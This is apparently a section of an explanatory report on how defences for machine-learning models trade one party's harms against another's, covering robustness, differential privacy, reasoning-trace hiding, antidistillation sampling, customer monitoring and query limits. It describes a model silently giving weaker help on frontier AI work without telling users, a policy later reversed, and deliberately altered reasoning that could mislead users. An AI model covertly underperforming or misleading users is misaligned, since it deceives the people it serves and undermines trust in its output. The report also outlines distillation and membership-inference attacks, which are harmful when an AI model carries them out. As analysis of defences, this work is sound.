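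MITRE's ATLAS comes closest to separating harms by who suffers them. It mainly sorts techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as keeping access to a system after a restart. But it also lists several kinds of external harm, including harm to users, harm to society, financial harm and theft of intellectual property. It does not rank them by severity.

Anyone who ranks the harms overall has to decide how much each party's losses count. Suppose the company that sells the risk score asks 100 people to score two harms from 0 to 10. Its staff give a copied model 9 and exposed records 5, while former patients give the copied model 1 and the exposed records 9.

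| Who answers | Copied model | Exposed records |
|---|---|---|
| 80 staff and 20 patients | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 20 staff and 80 patients | 2.6 | 8.2 |

Copying is rated the greater harm in the first survey and much the smaller one in the second, even though every staff member and every patient gives the same scores in both. Most practitioner surveys resemble the first survey, except that they include no patients.

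## Tests of defences that reduce one harm and worsen another

A company choosing defences for its model must also decide how much weight to give each party's losses. In the earlier example, rounding the risk score to "high" or "low" hinders the rival but gives doctors less precise scores. If the company stores every query to spot the rival, a thief who breaks in will find more patients' records. Training a model to resist the billing contractor's tricks can make it reveal more about the people in the training data. The theorems described earlier show that some conflicts are unavoidable under certain conditions, and experiments show how large they are in particular models.

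### Robust models can reveal who was in the training data

Developers usually protect a model from adversarial inputs with adversarial training. Each training step searches for the changes to the examples, within a small limit, that most increase the model's error, and then trains the model on the altered examples. The model learns to give the same answer to a training example and to inputs very close to it.

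In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether such defences make membership inference easier. They used six training methods, three that try out attacks during training and three "verifiable" methods that calculate a worst case no attack within a set limit can exceed. The data were 2,414 photographs of 38 people's faces, 70,000 pictures of clothing and 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker had to say whether an image came from the training data, and guessing would have been right half the time.

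| Images | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, most revealing robust method | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.9% | 76.1% | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| Clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Animals and vehicles | 57.4% | 75.7% | 0.15 → 0.51 |

The defence did work against altered inputs. On the animals and vehicles, the model's accuracy under attack rose from zero to 46.6 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.0 to 87.3 per cent. But the same model correctly classified 96 per cent of the altered photographs from its training data, and an attacker can use this difference to tell which photographs it was trained on. If the model stays confident when a photograph is slightly altered, the photograph was probably in the training data.

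The model leaked more information when it was trained to withstand larger changes to pixel values. Training it to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale raised the attacker's accuracy to 66.5 per cent. The accuracy was 72.4 per cent with 4 steps and 75.7 per cent with 8.

The verifiable methods were an exception on the clothing pictures. The attacker was less accurate against these models (50.6 to 52.7 per cent) than against the undefended one, but the models had learned poorly and misclassified 10 to 25 per cent of their own training images. Song and colleagues suspected that a model that has not fitted its training examples cannot reveal them. They tested this by using one verifiable method to train a model on a fifth of the animal and vehicle photographs, few enough for the model to fit. The attacker's accuracy was 71.5 per cent without the defence and as much as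 78.5 per cent with it.

This suggests that the hospital's risk score could become more robust with little loss of privacy, because a few dozen weights cannot fit 50,000 patients individually. The letter summariser has far more capacity to memorise. The data broker would also gain less from a robust model than the averages imply. If 1 per cent of the broker's records were members and the error rate were the same for members and non-members, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent.

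### Robustness and reconstructed faces

The same conflict appears in model inversion. An earlier study had used a model's accuracy on ordinary and attacked images to predict how many faces an attacker could reconstruct. The predictions were almost perfect for three defences but failed for newer ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the newer defences seemed to be exceptions only because the usual attack was too weak.

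They compared 13 kinds of model: nine built with privacy defences or as research tools, three trained with common techniques such as adversarial training, and one with no defence. They tested each with two collections of faces, two network designs and three versions of the attack, for 156 combinations in all. They fitted the formula to the undefended models and the three original defences, then used it to predict leakage from eight other kinds of model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.60 with the usual attack and scoring. With stronger attacks and an adversarially trained scoring classifier, the score rose to 0.74 and the typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points.

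The research tool in the study shows the conflict between privacy and robustness most clearly. Its designers made it rely on fragile patterns that people cannot see. On photographs of public figures, the strongest attack succeeded for only 5.8 per cent of its reconstructions, compared with 96.9 per cent for the undefended model. The two models were almost equally good at recognising faces (94.1 and 94.3 per cent), so the tool gained privacy with little loss of accuracy, but it was less robust. Smith and colleagues suggest that robust models depend on visible features such as eyes and noses, which an attacker also needs to reconstruct a face.

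Another apparent exception made the model less accurate. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the defence limited the attacker's success rate to 4.5 per cent, but the defended model recognised only 43 per cent of faces correctly, about half as many as the undefended model.

The relationship is probably real, but the figure of 0.74 may overstate its strength. The choice of scoring classifier changes the results, as the dispute over measuring inversion showed, and an adversarially trained classifier may give higher scores to images from models trained in the same way. The attackers also had the models' parameters, so the conflict matters most to a company that publishes its weights or has them stolen. It is not yet known whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a model easier to fool.

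### What differential privacy costs, and who pays

To train a network with differential privacy, developers usually cap how far each record can move the parameters in one step, then add random noise to the total. The noise has the largest effect on groups with few records. If a company published how many patients in each diagnostic group deteriorated, the standard noise for ε = 1 would typically change each count by about 1.4 patients. That would change the rate by 0.03 percentage points in a group of 5,000, but by 14 points in a group of ten.

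Small groups also fare worse when differential privacy is applied to training a network instead of to counting. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that accuracy fell most for groups with few examples. A model that guessed people's gender from photographs was already less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues tested medical predictions, including deaths in hospital. Accuracy fell steeply, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions. Protecting the 50,000 patients this way would therefore disadvantage some of them more than others.

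The average loss of accuracy depends on how much of the training has to be private. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a network from scratch on the animal and vehicle photographs that Song and colleagues used. It reached 81.4 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, about 14 points below Song and colleagues' ordinary network. The privacy guarantee at that ε still permits a nearly perfect membership test in the worst case.

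Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when training starts from a model already trained on public text. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues further trained such a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8 per cent at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2 per cent without privacy. The company could train its letter summariser this way, but the privacy guarantee would cover only the hospital's letters, not the public text.

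Google used differential privacy with ε = 2 throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from the training data, but VaultGemma was much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
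|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 26.5% | 38.3% |

Random guessing would get about 25 per cent on the science test. Google judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But Feldman's argument about rare examples would predict a large loss on factual questions, since many facts appear only a few times in the training data.

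VaultGemma's guarantee also protects less than it seems to, because it covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If a patient's phone number appeared in 50 separate letters, the limit for all 50 together would be ε = 100, which offers practically no protection. A hospital would need a guarantee for each patient, which requires more noise or much more data.

### Hiding probabilities and reasoning from customers

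Developers make a model harder to copy mainly by revealing less of what it computes. The 2024 restrictions on token probabilities affected researchers as well as customers, because researchers use these probabilities to check whether a model is overconfident or has memorised a text. The restrictions therefore make it harder for outsiders to check for leaks that harm data subjects.

Hiding probabilities would deprive the doctor of the exact figure and give the former patients almost no protection from the data broker. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that attackers who saw only labels did about as well as those who saw confidence scores. The label-only attackers tested how far they could alter a record before its label changed, which relies on something close to the weakness Song and colleagues found in robust models.

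Reasoning traces are more valuable to someone copying a model, and companies now guard them closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun in early July 2026, to make the company's models reveal their hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

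Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that reasoning summaries offer little protection against a capable developer trying to copy a model. Most tests of such defences stop once the student model has trained on the copied answers, but a real laboratory would probably continue with reinforcement learning. The researchers included that step. They collected summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and used a weak public model to fill in the missing steps. After reinforcement learning, the student models improved about as much as they would have with the full reasoning traces.

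The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and worked on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so summaries may better protect larger models or subjects where answers are harder to check. Removing steps from the answers themselves would slow copying more, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone copying the model.

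### Answers altered to spoil copying

A developer can also show the whole trace but make it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this by changing how the model picks each word. The method uses a small stand-in for the copyist's student model and estimates how much training on a word would increase the stand-in's errors. It then favours the harmful words. In simplified form, each word gets a weight:

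weight = original probability × e^(λ × estimated harm)

The developer chooses λ, the strength of the defence. Suppose a solution could continue with either of two words. The first has a probability of 60 per cent and an estimated harm of 0, and the second has a probability of 40 per cent and an estimated harm of 1.

| λ | Chance of the first word | Chance of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
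| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |

At λ = 1 the model usually picks the word it originally ranked lower. In tests on mathematics problems, the protected model still solved 70 per cent, while a student model trained on its traces performed worse than before that training. Simply making the protected model's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the protected model's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. The method also worked when the student and the stand-in came from different model families.

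Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with smaller models and added reinforcement learning. They tried the defence at three strengths, which cut the protected model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. A model that normally solved 80 problems out of 100 would therefore solve about 72, 56 or 11. At the two lower strengths, the student caught up almost completely with one trained on unaltered traces, and it did better than if it had not copied at all. Honest users would therefore get a worse model at these strengths, with almost no loss to the copyist. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, and no customer would pay for a model that had lost most of its ability.

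Measuring only accuracy can miss harm to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports cases in which antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless fragments or a mixture of languages. A score based on final answers would not reflect this damage, but a customer could no longer check the answer by reading the reasoning. The paper proposes a method that keeps the reasoning fluent.

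*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also aims for coherent traces, altering only a few influential parts so that the change is hard to detect. Readers would not see nonsense, but an honest user would find the alterations as hard to notice as a copyist would. If the letter summariser showed its reasoning, a doctor might follow a step that the company had changed to mislead its rival. The defence would then harm users in the way they fear an attacker would, though on a smaller scale.

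### Disputes over silent limits

Customers already suspect providers of weakening their models. In April 2026 many users complained that Claude had got worse at long tasks, and a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Some called it "AI shrinkflation". VentureBeat describes the claims as unproven and reports that Anthropic employees denied them. Users had benchmarks and anecdotes but could not check whether the company had changed anything.

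Anthropic did announce a hidden limit two months later, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. One paragraph of the 319-page system card said the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The model would not refuse the request or hand it to another model, and Anthropic would not tell users about the limit. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, preserved the paragraph's original wording.

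The limit was not primarily a defence against distillation, for which Fable 5 had a separate, visible safeguard. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own. It also said its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. Critics said the company was hindering its competitors. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

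Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible. Fable 5 now hands such requests to an older Opus model. The company warned that harmless requests might trigger the safeguard more often while it refined the system. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

A hidden limit does harm beyond the requests it affects. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the provider has held it back, so even unaffected results become harder to trust. If the redirection in the Fable 5.1 prompt-injection tests had been secret, outside testers would have attributed the older model's failures to the new one.

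### Watching customers to catch copyists

Traffic monitoring leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it requires the company to learn more about its customers. Anthropic said in February that it had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise distillation, and tools to detect coordination between accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

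Requests from someone copying a model look suspicious only in combination, as the campaigns against Claude showed, so the company must compare requests across accounts and keep records long enough to detect the copying. If a pattern becomes clear only after 10,000 similar requests and the copyist sends 500 a day, the company needs 20 days of records. One week of records would contain only 3,500 of those requests.

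Shorter retention therefore protects patients whose data appear in the hospital's queries, but it also helps someone who copies the model slowly. The company could reduce this conflict by deleting the text and keeping only a numerical summary of each request. Anthropic has promised not to retain its business customers' data, as described earlier, and relies on automated monitoring instead.

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted.

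This is a large reduction, but it can include only the copying that Anthropic detects. It also does not mean that copyists gain 90 to 99 per cent less ability. If a similar cut had applied to Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would have remained, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 student models.

This protection can cost honest customers money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even when the customer gets no answer. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million come from people trying to copy the model, and the classifiers block 900 of them. If the classifiers also blocked 0.1 per cent of the honest requests, they would block 999, so more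 than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Identity checks burden particular groups. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copyists had most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and independent researchers who look for faults in models use the same routes. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government-issued identification before giving them access to its most advanced models.

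Identity documents are valuable to thieves, so a model developer that collects pictures of them to stop people copying its model risks having those pictures stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Discord had collected them to check users' ages.

Preventing model copying can also protect users' privacy. When Anthropic closes an account that another company is using to forward its customers' requests, that account stops sending those customers' passwords and documents to Anthropic. A fair comparison would count both the people whom monitoring exposes and the people whose data it stops from being forwarded, but nobody seems to have published one.

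### Defences that help more than one party

Removing duplicates from training data improves language models with almost no drawback. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models with and without repeated text in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). The models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Anthropic lists deduplication among the cleaning methods it used for Fable 5.

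The usual deduplication methods remove repeated passages, so they would keep 50 different letters that contain the same phone number. They also leave passages that appear only once, and Al Sahili and colleagues' attack completed half of such passages in its test set. Deduplication does not prevent prompt injection or make a model much harder to copy.

Removing duplicates from tables of patient records can distort the risks a model learns. Suppose 100 patients have identical values in the risk score's inputs, and ten of them deteriorated. Deleting identical rows would leave one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, so the model would learn a risk of 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The company should delete extra copies of the same patient's record, but keep the records of different patients whose values match.

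Removing personal details that the task does not need is more dependable. A patient's phone number is irrelevant to their condition, so the company loses little by deleting it from every letter. This protects the number whether an attacker questions the model, copies it or steals its weights, because the number was never in the training data. The broker could still infer a diagnosis, because the model has to learn from diagnoses.

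Query limits also work against several attacks, but better against some than others. The table applies a limit of 1,000 queries a day to figures from experiments described earlier.

| Attack | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple membership test on one record | 1 | Less than a day |
| Copying a logistic regression | 41 on average | Less than a day |
| Finding an adversarial input | Typically under 1,000 | A day or less |
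| Copying the model that recognised 40 faces | 41,216 | 42 days |
| Collecting 2,934 contact details from Enron emails | 315,000 | 315 days |

The limit would hardly inconvenience the broker, the rival or the contractor, but a large hospital might exceed it on a busy day. It would slow down anyone collecting data in bulk, unless they opened more accounts. Someone with 42 accounts could copy the face-recognition model in one day. To enforce the limit, the company would need to know which accounts belong to the same person, which would require the monitoring and identity checks that reduce its other customers' privacy.
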